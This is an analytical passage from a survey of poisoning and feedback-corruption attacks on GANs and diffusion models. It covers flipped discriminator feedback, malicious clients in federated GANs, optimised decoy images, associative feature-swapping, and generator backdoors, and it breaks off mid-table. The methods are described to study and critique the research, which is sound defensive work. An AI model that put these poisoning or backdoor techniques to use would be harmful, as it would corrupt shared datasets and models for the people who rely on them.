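This result locates the lowest point of the objective, which training may never reach. For data that are half 3s and half 8s, with $\rho = 0.1$, the objective first rises as the generator drops 8s. It falls below the value for an exact copy of the data only when 8s make up less than about one in 5,500 of the generated images. More generally, an exact copy remains a local minimum as long as $\rho$ is below 0.25. A GAN that already fits the data well can therefore probably withstand rare flips. The danger is greatest at the start of training, when the generated images look nothing like the data.

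### Objectives that tolerate false feedback

The flipped update in the example was so large because the logarithm is much steeper near 0 than near 1. Xu and colleagues replace it with a symmetric function, one that is strictly increasing, differentiable and satisfies $f(\theta) = -f(1-\theta)$. The simplest is $f(\theta) = \theta - 0.5$. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[f(1-D(x))]$$

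For the image with a score of 0.2, the slope under this linear function is −0.16 without a flip and +0.16 with one. A flipped update now cancels exactly one honest update, so the net change follows the honest updates, which are the majority.

Xu and colleagues prove that if both networks use a symmetric function and the discriminator is ideal, the optimal generator copies the data exactly under any mostly honest adversary, whatever $\psi$ it applies. The proof depends on a change in the ideal discriminator. It now gives 1 wherever the training data are more common than the generated data, and 0 wherever they are less common. True scores therefore carry the strongest possible signal, and a false score can at worst cancel one true score. For the flipping adversary, the generator's objective works out as

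$$2(1-2\rho)\,f(1)\,\mathrm{TV}(P,G)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. With $\rho = 0.4$ the objective is only a fifth as steep as without flips, but its minimum is still at $G = P$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the signal vanishes.

A weaker design keeps the logarithm for the discriminator and uses a symmetric function only for the generator. The ideal discriminator can then give intermediate scores, such as 0.6, which carry little signal. If the attacker returns 0 instead of 0.6 with probability 0.3, the average signal under the linear function is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.08, so the false scores outweigh the true ones despite being in the minority. The theorem for this design rules out such cases by requiring $\psi$ to leave a score of 0.5 unchanged, and either to keep the scores in order or to reverse them by no more than a full flip would.

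The linear objective closely resembles that of a Wasserstein GAN, and Xu and colleagues suggest this may help explain why those GANs train well. But the proof requires scores between 0 and 1. A critic's raw scores are unbounded, so one false score could outweigh many true ones.

### Simulations

Xu and colleagues first tested GANs on points from eight Gaussian clusters spaced evenly around a circle. With $\rho = 0.4$ and the discriminator's weights clipped at 0.1, GANs with symmetric objectives learned all eight clusters, but the standard GAN did not. Learning took longer under attack, as the factor $1-2\rho$ would suggest, and Xu and colleagues trained for 180,000 steps at $\rho = 0.4$, compared with 50,000 without flips.

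They then gave the discriminator wider layers and repeated the test ten times at each of several clipping thresholds. Clipping at 0.05 gave the standard GAN some protection even at $\rho = 0.4$. Clipping this tightly kept the discriminator's scores close to 0.5, where the average slope $\rho - D$ still has the correct sign. The symmetric versions worked over a wider range of thresholds.

For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the adversary returned the true score $D$ with probability 0.7 and $1-D$, $\sqrt{D}$ or $D^2$ with probability 0.1 each. Without clipping, the standard GAN learned all ten digits from true scores but collapsed to what looked like a single output under attack. Over ten runs per setting, it failed completely under attack at every clipping threshold above 0.1. The symmetric versions still produced all the digits in roughly equal proportions. To isolate the effect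 of the objective, Xu and colleagues had removed batch normalisation, which often stabilises training, from the generator. The standard GAN may therefore have been more fragile than one in ordinary use.

They also adapted the symmetric objectives to raw scores and trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The Inception Score, which rates the quality and variety of images (higher is better), was between 7.76 and 7.93, against 7.86 for a comparable Wasserstein GAN. The new objectives therefore lost little image quality, but the test included no attacker, so it did not measure their robustness with unbounded scores.

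### Participants who could corrupt the feedback

The condition that feedback be mostly honest makes more sense when many parties supply feedback and only some are malicious than when an attacker controls the only discriminator and could falsify every score. This can happen in a multi-discriminator GAN, where a central server trains the generator and each client trains a discriminator on private data and sends back gradients.

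*Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested this arrangement with clients who had no data to contribute but wanted the finished generator. These free-riders returned gradients from untrained discriminators with random weights. Five honest clients held 5,000 images each, and between zero and five free-riders joined them. In one variant, clients also swapped discriminators from time to time, which normally helps prevent overfitting. The table gives the average FID over three runs.

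| Free-riders | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| 1 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| 5 | 99.7 | 95.7 | 102.0 |

Swapping made a single free-rider much more harmful on CIFAR-10, because an honest client could trade a trained discriminator for a useless one. The images were poor even without free-riders. The generator received only two updates in each of the 100 rounds, so part of the damage may just be slower learning. But the free-riders' feedback was uninformative rather than deliberately wrong, so a hostile client could probably do more harm.

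If the server takes a plain average of the gradients, a single client can reverse the generator's update. Suppose nine honest clients send the same gradient $g$ and a tenth sends $-19g$. The average is $-g$, so the generator moves in the wrong direction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) studies Byzantine workers, participants who may send any numbers and may know what everyone else has sent. Standard distributed training with plain averaging cannot tolerate even one. Better ways of combining the gradients can help only while the Byzantine workers are a minority. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues also requires an honest majority, but it limits each false score to the range from 0 to 1, and a client who returns gradients directly faces no such limit.

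In a federated GAN, each client usually trains both a generator and a discriminator, and the server averages the clients' networks. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, showed how a bad discriminator can do damage even if it is never shared. They simulated four hospitals that shared only their generators. One malicious hospital followed the training protocol but pasted the same small patch into the corner of all its images. Jin and Li divided 3,297 photographs of skin lesions equally among the hospitals in one experiment and 5,856 chest X-rays in another.

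They measured the damage with LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a pretrained network's features, with lower values for more similar images. With a 32×32-pixel patch on 256×256-pixel images, LPIPS rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign skin lesions and from 0.37 to 0.62 for normal chest X-rays. The attacked images had lost the details needed for a diagnosis. Jin and Li reported in an earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), that a patch covering less than 0.5% of the image was enough to corrupt the output.

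An ideal GAN trained on all these images together would have put the patch on a quarter of its output and left the rest clean. Jin and Li attribute the much wider damage to the malicious hospital's discriminator, which soon learned to recognise real images by the patch alone. Its feedback then gave the local generator no useful guidance, and averaging spread the harm to the other hospitals. Jin and Li call the attack a backdoor, but it needs no trigger after training because the ordinary output is already spoiled.

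*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) describes a more selective attack. Malicious clients relabel images of one class as another, for example 3s as 8s, and can also make these images count five times in their own training. If the classes are equally common and 10 of 50 clients are malicious, Shah and Ghosh's formula predicts that 3s will make up half of the output for "8" with the fivefold weighting and a sixth without it. The formula treats the clients' data as one pool, which is only an approximation when the server averages network weights.

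Shah and Ghosh report that this attack on MNIST barely changed overall FID, from 9.1 to 9.3, but raised FID for the target class from 10.3 to 23.0. These results need independent confirmation. Their measurements of how far the target class moved rise and dip at almost the same numbers of malicious clients on all three datasets, which would be surprising in separate experiments. They also state that overall FID changed by less than 6% on CIFAR-10, but their figures, 52.6 and 56.0, give a rise of 6.5%. Finally, they argue that a weak attack should barely change the target class, but with only five malicious clients and no extra weight, the measured change on MNIST was almost half of what it was with all 50.

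### False feedback compared with planted data

An ideal GAN trained on data that includes planted samples still produces every honest group, only less often. False feedback can remove whole groups, and an attacker can adjust it during training after looking at what the generator produces. An attacker with full control of the feedback could substitute a discriminator trained on other data and train the generator to produce a different distribution. Rawat and colleagues describe a related attack in which whoever runs the training adds a second discriminator for the attacker's target.

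This access is much harder to get. An attacker can plant images on a website once, long before anyone trains the GAN, but corrupting the feedback requires access to the training run itself, usually for many rounds. In a medical project, the participants may be a few institutions that know one another. Jin and Li assumed that the organisers could enforce the training protocol on trusted hardware, which would prevent a client from sending invented gradients but not from training on doctored images. The attack can also be easy to notice. In the MNIST simulation, the discriminator's scores stayed at extreme values until the standard GAN's training broke down with numerical errors, whereas planted samples leave an ideal GAN's final training loss unchanged.

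## Experiments that insert manipulated images into GAN training

An attacker without access to the discriminator's feedback may still be able to add images to the training set. An ideal GAN would reproduce any added images in proportion to their share of the set, but real training is imperfect, so images designed to mislead the discriminator might do more harm than the same number of merely bad ones. Rudavskyy and Miri (2022) tested this idea in an early controlled experiment, reported in *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*.

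Rudavskyy and Miri attacked four types of GAN: the basic conditional GAN (CGAN); the AC-GAN, a conditional GAN with an extra component that predicts each image's class; the original Wasserstein GAN (WGAN); and WGAN-GP, which replaces WGAN's weight clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient. The training data were MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing and was meant as a harder substitute for MNIST's handwritten digits. They used two kinds of manipulated image, which made up 10% or 20% of each training set, and repeated each of the 32 resulting settings 50 times.

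### Two kinds of decoy

Rudavskyy and Miri call the inserted images decoys. To make them, the attacker first trains a GAN with settings similar to the victim's. Early-epoch decoys come from a generator trained for only one or two passes through the data, so they are malformed but share some features with the real data. Downgrade decoys start as genuine training images.

The attacker then alters both kinds of image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels to move a network's output towards a chosen target while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The network here is the fully trained discriminator from the attacker's own GAN. The target is a score of 1 for early-epoch decoys, so that crude images look more real to the discriminator, and 0 for downgrade decoys, so that good images look less real. The decoys then replace part of the victim's training data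 and keep the original labels. The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture and settings but not its weights.

It is not obvious that this should work, because the victim's discriminator trains on the decoys as real data and so learns to give them high scores, whether the attacker raised or lowered their scores on a different discriminator. Any harm beyond that of ordinary bad data must come from differences between actual and idealized training, or from the altered pixels making the decoys worse images to copy.

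### Two baselines

Rudavskyy and Miri compared each attack with a GAN trained on clean data and with one whose training set contained the same share of early-epoch images without the pixel changes. Almost any bad data will worsen a GAN's output, so the second baseline is needed to separate the damage caused by the optimised pixel changes from the damage an attacker could do without optimisation.

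Rudavskyy and Miri scored the GANs by FID and drew a box plot of the 50 scores for each setting, with the box spanning the middle half. They counted an attack as successful only if its box did not overlap the box of either baseline. In a successful attack, therefore, at least three quarters of the attacked GANs did worse than three quarters of the GANs in each baseline. A much smaller gap would have been statistically significant, but they found that such gaps made no visible difference to the images. With so many repeats and such a strict rule, the successes are unlikely to be due to chance.

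The second baseline is still an imperfect control because it has no version in which the early-epoch images carry random noise as strong as the optimised changes. The extra damage could therefore come from noise in general. The optimised changes were probably large, since pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and the limit on the change was 1.0. If that limit applied to each pixel separately, a pixel could move half the distance from black to white. The comparison is even less exact for downgrade decoys, because they began as genuine images and the baseline images did not.

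FID may also be too sensitive to this kind of change. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) attacked FID with pixel perturbations and proposed a version based on a more robust image classifier. Rudavskyy and Miri aimed their perturbations at the discriminator, not FID's classifier, so the size of this effect in their experiment is unknown.

### Thirteen successes in 32 settings

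The attack beat both baselines in 13 of the 32 settings. The table shows how many of the four attacks on each GAN and dataset succeeded.

| GAN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| AC-GAN | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| WGAN | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| WGAN-GP | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The attack succeeded against WGAN-GP in every setting, but in only 5 of 24 cases against the other three GANs combined. Early-epoch decoys did more damage than downgrade decoys in 11 of the 13 successful cases, with an average FID difference of about 5% in those 11.

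Rudavskyy and Miri conclude that such attacks are hard to carry out in practice, but work better against GANs with more complex loss functions and on more complex data. The claim about loss functions fits the contrast between WGAN and WGAN-GP. It fits less well with the AC-GAN, which was vulnerable more often than WGAN even though Rudavskyy and Miri describe the Wasserstein loss as more sophisticated. The claim about data conflicts with their own results, since eight attacks succeeded on MNIST and five on the harder Fashion-MNIST.

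Other explanations are possible. WGAN-GP may learn its training data, including the decoys, more faithfully than the other GANs do. Its scores may also vary less from run to run, which would shorten the boxes, so a smaller rise in FID would separate them. Rudavskyy and Miri also made the decoys for the two conditional GANs from a single class to save computation, which may have confined the damage to one label and reduced its effect on the overall FID.

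### The filtering test

Someone who suspects poisoning could try to remove the decoys before training. Rudavskyy and Miri tested a filter based on Defense-GAN, which uses a generator trained on clean data. This generator can closely match a genuine image but should do worse on a decoy, so the filter flags poorly matched images as suspect. A stricter threshold catches more decoys but also discards more genuine images. Rudavskyy and Miri treated the loss of 20–30% of the data as acceptable.

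After filtering, the attack still beat both baselines in three settings, all on WGAN-GP and Fashion-MNIST. With 20% decoys, the median FID was 130 for early-epoch decoys and 124 for downgrade decoys, which is 9% and 4% worse than the 119 for unoptimised bad data. With 10% decoys, only the early-epoch kind beat both baselines, and its advantage was 3.5%.

These FIDs are projections, because retraining all the GANs on filtered data would have taken too much computing time. Rudavskyy and Miri instead calculated how many decoys the filter would leave and assumed that FID falls linearly with the number of decoys. The projection doesn't appear to account for the genuine images that the filter discards, although a smaller training set can itself make a GAN worse. The filter may also have had an unrealistic advantage. It used the same GAN, trained on the same data, that the attacker used to make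 the decoys, and Rudavskyy and Miri acknowledge that the detection rates may be too optimistic.

They also suggest that early-epoch decoys could get past a human inspector. Downgrade decoys show a recognisable digit or garment under a regular pattern of noise, which hints at tampering, while early-epoch decoys often look like shapeless errors. An inspector might still discard the errors without suspecting an attack, and the experiment did not involve human inspectors.

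### Is 10% really the minimum?

Rudavskyy and Miri state that their attack needs decoys in at least 10% of the training set, and that the downgrade version needs between 10% and 20%. But they tested only 10% and 20%, so the experiment can't show what 5% or 1% would do. Their filtering result suggests that less than 10% could be enough. If the filter caught half the decoys in a set with 10% and discarded a quarter of the genuine images, decoys would make up about 7% of what was left.

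Experiments with random contamination used smaller proportions of contaminated images. They mainly tested defences, but each also included an ordinary GAN trained on the contaminated data for comparison. In *When OT meets MoM* (2020), random noise images made up 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and a WGAN reproduced the noise.

The clearest figures come from *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset* (2023), which mixed handwritten digits into CIFAR-10. The ordinary model, DDGAN, had an FID of 3.75 on clean data. It is a hybrid that generates an image in four denoising steps, which are trained against a discriminator. The last column of the table shows what a straight line between the clean and 10% results would predict.

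| Digits in training set | Digits in output | Measured FID | FID on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 4.76 | 7.1 |
| 5% | 4.1% | 8.81 | 9.3 |
| 7% | 6.9% | 9.55 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 14.77 | 14.77 |

The share of digits in the output stays close to their share in the training set, as the theory of the ideal GAN predicts. FID had already risen by a quarter at 3%, so there is no sign of a threshold at 10%. The straight line overestimates FID at every dose in between, most of all at 3%. If FID behaved the same way in the experiment by Rudavskyy and Miri, their projection overstates the harm that remains after filtering. But the table gives only one value per dose, so some of the unevenness may be variation between runs.

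A simplified calculation shows why the curve can bend. Suppose FID used only one feature, with a variance of 1 in both the clean and the planted images, and the average planted image lay at a distance $d$ from the average clean one. A GAN that copied the mixture exactly would score

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\varepsilon d)^2 + \left(\sqrt{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2}-1\right)^2$$

The first term comes from the shift in the mean and the second from the wider spread. With $d = 1$, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.2 almost quadruples FID, from 0.012 to 0.046. With $d = 10$, FID rises from 5.7 to 13.8, a factor of 2.4, and the factor approaches 2 at still larger distances. FID therefore grows roughly linearly with $\varepsilon$ when the planted images look nothing like the data, but a small fraction of planted images that resemble the data hardly changes it.

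*A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset* also varied the kind of planted image at a fixed dose of 5%, with celebrity faces as the clean data. DDGAN's FID was 12.95 with handwritten digits, 10.68 with clothing, 9.83 with photographs of churches and 6.48 with upside-down faces. The dose an attacker needs therefore depends on what the planted images look like.

### How much harm random contamination does

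Tian, Su and Yu (2023), in *Leveraging Contaminated Datasets to Learn Clean-Data Distribution with Purified Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the effect of random contamination over a wider range. For most datasets, they picked one class as the desired data and contaminated it with ordinary images from five other classes. For CelebA, they divided the faces into bald and not bald. They repeated each setting ten times with new random choices and computed FID against desired test images only. The table shows average results for LSGAN, an otherwise ordinary GAN whose loss uses squared errors instead of logarithms.

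| Dataset | Clean | 10% contaminated | 50% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.98 | 17.90 | 30.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 41.00 | 46.38 | 73.87 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 22.40 | 24.88 | 30.09 |
| CelebA | 36.41 | 39.10 | 55.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.68 | 57.85 | 63.79 |

At 10%, FID rose by between 7% and 28%. At 20%, it rose by 53% on MNIST and 26% on Fashion-MNIST. In the filtered Fashion-MNIST test, Rudavskyy and Miri's pixel optimisation raised FID by at most 9% over plain bad data. The GANs and set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the damage comes from including bad images and relatively little from optimising them. An attacker may well gain more by planting extra images than by optimising each one.

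Individual results varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between repeats was about 10 points, more than twice the rise at 10% contamination. Part of that spread came from the choice of class, because some classes are harder to generate than others.

FID also can't show which part of the output has changed. It could rise by the same amount if a tenth of the images were junk and the rest perfect, or if every image were slightly blurred. The two cases would probably affect clustering differently, since the first adds a foreign group and the second makes the existing groups harder to separate. Counting the foreign images, as in the DDGAN experiment, helps distinguish them. Rudavskyy and Miri reported no such count, so it is unclear whether their victim models copied the decoys or produced worse digits and clothes in general.

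In *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020) replaced part of CIFAR-10 with digits or uniform noise, keeping the total at 50,000 images. FID against the clean data rose with the share of these outliers. When the outliers were digits, a WGAN generated both digits and CIFAR-10-style images.

In another test, they changed only the proportion of men in CelebA, without inserting any foreign images. They then used an attribute classifier to count the men among the generated faces.

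| Men in training set | Men in output of ordinary GAN |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.23% |
| 5% | 7.42% |
| 10% | 12.16% |
| 20% | 21.29% |

The GAN seems to produce too many men when they are rare, but the classifier's mistakes could explain this. A classifier that mistook about 3% of women for men and 7% of men for women would give nearly the same figures even if the GAN copied the proportions exactly. Either way, the output follows the training set, so using genuine-looking images to change the size of a group probably works in practice as well as in theory.

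### Later and larger tests

No independent group seems to have repeated the decoy experiment. A master's thesis from the same university, *Security of Generative Adversarial Networks*, reports the same four GANs, datasets and doses, so it doesn't count as a replication. It also claims that current countermeasures probably can't protect differentially private GANs, whose training limits what the model can reveal about any single record.

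Training time is one likely reason. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) reports 20 hours on one graphics card to train StyleGAN 2, a much larger network that generates realistic faces. At that rate, training the 1,600 attacked GANs in Rudavskyy and Miri's design would take more than three and a half years on a single card, not counting any baselines.

Tests on larger GANs have therefore mostly used random contamination and few runs. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) trained StyleGAN 2 on a mixture of 80% celebrity faces and 20% handwritten digits, once with the standard objective and once with a modified one. The modified version produced almost no digits. The standard version apparently did reproduce them, but the comparison is based on sample images, without a count. Neither this experiment nor the one with DDGAN optimised the planted images against the discriminator,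 so it is still unknown whether decoys would do extra harm to a modern GAN.

Some recent work suggests that overall image quality is a poor indicator of poisoning. *VAGUEGAN* (2025), which is unrelated to the federated-learning attack of the same name, claims that poisoned GANs and diffusion models can produce better-looking images than clean ones. The evidence is weak because the paper measures the attack's success with a proxy of its own design. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) changed how often pairs of features occur together in a GAN's training images. FID changed significantly in only two of six settings on a two-sided test.

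## Experiments that change chosen features or plant hidden outputs

In most of the experiments so far, the planted images were foreign to the data or visibly damaged. An attacker can also use only genuine images and change which features occur together. Mohus, Li and Yang proposed such an attack in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (November 2025) and tested it on a GAN and a diffusion model. A backdoor attacker instead wants a generator that behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger.

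### Swapping images without changing any feature's frequency

Some features, such as an open mouth or lipstick, are either present in an image or absent. An attacker can make two of them occur together slightly more often without changing how many images have each one. The attacker replaces an image that has only the open mouth with one that has both features, which adds one image with lipstick. The attacker then replaces an image that has only lipstick with one that has neither feature, which removes one image with lipstick.

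Suppose a set of 1,000 images has 250 of each combination, and the attacker makes each replacement 100 times.

| | Without lipstick | With lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth closed | 250 → 350 | 250 → 150 |
| Mouth open | 250 → 150 | 250 → 350 |

Every row and column still adds up to 500, so each feature's marginal, or overall frequency, stays at 50%. The association shift $\delta$ is the share of the data that moves into each of the two growing cells, here 0.1. The attacker therefore has to replace $2\delta$, or 20%, of the images. Each replacement removes an image with only one of the features, so $\delta$ can't exceed the share of the rarer of the two kinds of single-feature image.

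To measure the effect, Mohus, Li and Yang use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no features. Let $P_{01}$ be the share of images that lack the first feature and have the second, and so on for the other three combinations. Let $u = P(F_1=0)$ and $v = P(F_2=0)$ be the shares that lack each feature. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{P_{00}P_{11}-P_{01}P_{10}}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

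The attack raises $P_{00}$ and $P_{11}$ by $\delta$ and lowers the other two by $\delta$. The denominator contains only marginals, so it doesn't change. The numerator becomes

$$(P_{00}+\delta)(P_{11}+\delta)-(P_{01}-\delta)(P_{10}-\delta) = P_{00}P_{11}-P_{01}P_{10}+\delta$$

because the $\delta^2$ terms cancel and the four shares sum to 1. For independent features, $P_{00}P_{11}$ equals $P_{01}P_{10}$, which leaves

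$$r = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

With $u = v = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the correlation is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The attacker can replace fewer images when the features are rare. If each feature occurs in 10% of the images, $\delta = 0.036$ gives the same correlation, and the attacker replaces about 7% of the set.

When the features are already correlated, the attack adds the same amount to the existing correlation. A negative $\delta$ makes the features occur together less often, and the right value of $\delta$ erases a genuine association.

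The attacker must know the dataset and be able to replace chosen images, for example by publishing an altered copy of an open collection, but needs no knowledge of the victim's model. An attacker who can only add images must plant more of them. For two independent features that each occur in half the images, the most effective addition that preserves these frequencies is a set in which the features always occur together or not at all. If such images make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the final set, the correlation is $\varepsilon$. A correlation of 0.4 therefore requires 40% planted images, twice the share needed by an attacker who can choose which images to replace.

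### Six attacks on two kinds of model

Mohus, Li and Yang attacked DDPM-IP, a diffusion model, and Diffusion StyleGAN, a GAN that adds noise to both real and generated images before the discriminator scores them. They used two pairs of facial features from CelebA and two pairs of ingredients from Recipe1M, a collection of recipes with photographs of the dishes. All images were 64×64 pixels. DDPM-IP didn't train stably on Recipe1M, which left six combinations of model and feature pair.

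For each one, they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models with different random seeds. Each model took four to eight days to train on one graphics card. Classifiers then identified the chosen features in the generated images. The table gives the average correlation in the output.

| Feature pair | Model | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
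| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six correlations moved in the intended direction, and the changes were statistically significant. Ten models per condition is a large number given the computing required, so it seems well supported that a GAN trained on altered associations reproduces them to some degree. However, the change for olive oil and eggs was tiny. The classifiers were also less reliable for ingredients than for faces, understandably, since eggs are hard to see in a finished cake.

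The attack worked much less well on continuous features. Mohus, Li and Yang tried to change the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image. In theory, swapping two images' values so that high values are paired with high values always raises the correlation and leaves both averages unchanged. In practice, they had to replace each image with the nearest match from a limited pool. Only one of six such attacks on the GAN changed the correlation significantly. On the diffusion model, an attack meant to strengthen the correlation between green and blue weakened it and raised the average of both colours.

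### Where the replacement images came from

The largest change in the table, for high cheekbones and male, required poisoning more than half of the training images. In the clean training set, 29% of the images showed men without high cheekbones, 13% men with high cheekbones, 26% women without and 32% women with. In their worked example for this pair, Mohus, Li and Yang replaced all the images of men without high cheekbones and an equal number of images of women with high cheekbones, a total of 70,170 of the 121,599 training images (58%).

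The researchers took the replacement images from a part of CelebA that they had held out from training. They say this pool limits an attacker to replacing at most 20% of the total dataset, and less if no image may appear twice. These statements are hard to reconcile with the worked example, in which the attack needed 35,085 images of men with high cheekbones. The pool would have held about 40,500 images, of which some 5,300 fit that description.

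Without duplicates, the attacker could have raised the correlation in the training data only from −0.25 to about −0.07. A GAN trained on such data would be very unlikely to have produced a correlation of 0.440. The experiment must therefore have taken images from somewhere else or reused them, with each image of a man with high cheekbones reused nearly seven times on average. Heavy reuse would make the attack much easier to notice, because a routine search for duplicates would find it. It also makes the training set less varied, which could change the output in ways unrelated to the association.

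### Why the output changed less than the data

The rounded shares in the worked example imply a correlation of about 0.94 in the poisoned training data. The models reproduced only part of this correlation.

| High cheekbones and male | Training data | GAN output | Diffusion output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.25 | −0.135 | −0.063 |
| Poisoned | about 0.94 | 0.440 | 0.161 |

The GAN's output had roughly half the correlation of its training data, whether or not the data were poisoned. It seems to have copied the attacker's association about as well as a genuine one. The diffusion model reproduced only a quarter of the clean correlation and about a sixth of the poisoned one. Because it copied associations poorly in general, its weaker response to the poisoning isn't good evidence that diffusion models resist the attack.

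Mohus, Li and Yang suggest two reasons for the loss. Generative models are trained to produce convincing images and may fail to reproduce finer statistical relationships, especially for rare combinations. The classifiers that identify features in the output also make mistakes, which weaken the measured correlation. If a classifier were right about cheekbones for 85% of faces and about sex for 97%, with errors equally likely in both directions and both features in half the images, the measured correlation would be the true one multiplied by 0.70 × 0.94, or about 0.66. Even a perfect copy of the poisoned data would then have a measured correlation of only 0.62. Errors of this size would explain much of the loss, but not all of it.

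A further reason appears in their example of the statistical test, which lists how often high cheekbones occurred in the output of the ten clean and ten poisoned GANs. The values range from 5.8% to 50.6% and average 22%, compared with about 45% in the training images. Either the GANs produced too few faces with high cheekbones or the classifier failed to recognise many of them. When one feature is much rarer than the other, the two can't be perfectly correlated. If 22% of the faces have high cheekbones and 42% are male, the highest possible correlation is about 0.62, so a value of 0.440 is closer to the maximum than it looks.

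These numbers also weaken the claim that the attack preserves each feature's frequency in the output. Mohus, Li and Yang base this claim on tests that found no significant difference between clean and poisoned models. With only ten models in each group and values that vary so widely, a test could easily miss a shift of ten percentage points. The proof that feature frequencies stay fixed applies only to the training data.

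### Smaller doses

An attacker rarely controls 58% of a training set, so the experiment with smaller shares is more informative about realistic attacks. Mohus, Li and Yang varied the attacker's share from 5% to 30% in steps of 5%, using the GAN and the open mouth and lipstick features. They again trained ten models for each share, but for less than half as long as in the main experiment.

The correlation in the output rose steadily with the attacker's share. The difference from clean models was not significant at a 5% share (p = 0.16), but it was significant at 10% (p = 0.04) and became clearer at each higher share, with p = 0.002 at 20%. The study describes the effect as significant above 10%, but based on its figures, the effect was also significant at 10%.

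The result at 5% doesn't show that small doses have no effect, because the correlation formula is linear in $\delta$ and has no threshold. If both features occur in half the images and the attacker uses every controlled image for a swap, a 5% share raises the correlation in the training data by 0.1. If the GAN passes on half of this, the correlation in its output rises by 0.05, and ten models may be too few to distinguish that from ordinary variation between runs. A shift that small would probably matter little for most uses of the data.

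### Why FID can miss the change

Mohus, Li and Yang computed FID between each model's output and its own training set, because a real victim would usually have only the poisoned data. This comparison can't reveal that the data were wrong.

A clean reference set would help, but perhaps not much. Suppose FID used only two features, each scaled to a variance of 1. They are independent in the clean images and have a correlation of 0.4 in the generated ones. The means agree, so only the covariance term contributes:

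$$\mathrm{FID} = \left(\sqrt{1.4}-1\right)^2+\left(\sqrt{0.6}-1\right)^2 \approx 0.08$$

The numbers 1.4 and 0.6 are the variances of the generated data along the two diagonal directions, where the clean data have a variance of 1. If one feature occurred in half the clean images, raising its frequency to about 64% would have given the same score. The real FID uses 2,048 numbers per image, and small differences in all the others can make a change in one pair hard to detect.

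Some changes would escape even a clean reference set. FID compares means and covariances, and a covariance describes only two features at a time. Imagine three independent features that each occur in half the images, so that all eight combinations are equally common. An attacker keeps only the four combinations with an even number of features present. Each feature still occurs in half the images and every pair is still uncorrelated, so FID computed on these three features would be exactly 0, although half the combinations have vanished. Inception-v3's numbers depend on the image in more complicated ways, so the real score might move a little. (The paper also describes a procedure for poisoning more than two features, but it works by changing pairs, and Mohus, Li and Yang did not test it because too few images had the necessary combinations.)

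In the experiment, FID changed significantly in three of the six settings, one more than stated earlier, and all three involved the GAN. For high cheekbones and male, the p-value was below 0.001, which means that almost every poisoned GAN had a higher FID than almost every clean one. FID was also higher for open mouth and lipstick, but lower for vanilla extract and baking soda. Mohus, Li and Yang required a stealthy attack to cause no significant difference in FID, so these three attacks did not meet their condition.

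They reply that a victim has no clean models for comparison and would see only one FID value, which looks normal. This is reasonable, and the clean and poisoned curves in their plots end close together. Their claim that the images look the same to human inspectors has weaker support, because it rests on sample images, not a test with people. An inspector would also have to tally features across many images to notice that some features appear together too often. Someone who clusters the images could be affected much sooner, since a strong enough association leaves two large groups instead of four.

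### Backdoors that leave the ordinary output intact

Associative poisoning alters the output for everyone who uses the generator, while a backdoor should affect only the output for the trigger. Planting images is a poor way to create a backdoor. Rawat and colleagues could make a GAN reproduce planted target images reasonably well only at a dose that spoiled its ordinary output. This happens because an ordinary GAN trains on images without paired latent codes, so someone who supplies only images can influence how often the target appears but not which code produces it. More poison makes the target clearer but also makes it appear more often in normal use, and with less poison the generator may not learn the target at all.

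An attacker who wants to tie the target to a chosen code therefore has to control the training or alter the finished generator. Rawat and colleagues tested three such attacks. The first trains a compromised generator from the start. The other two alter a finished generator, and one of them also enlarges the network. The target was an icon of a devil's face, which looks nothing like the training images. The table compares the FID of the compromised generators' ordinary output with that of a clean GAN and of BAAAN, an earlier attack that uses a second discriminator.

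| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.7 | 51.4 |
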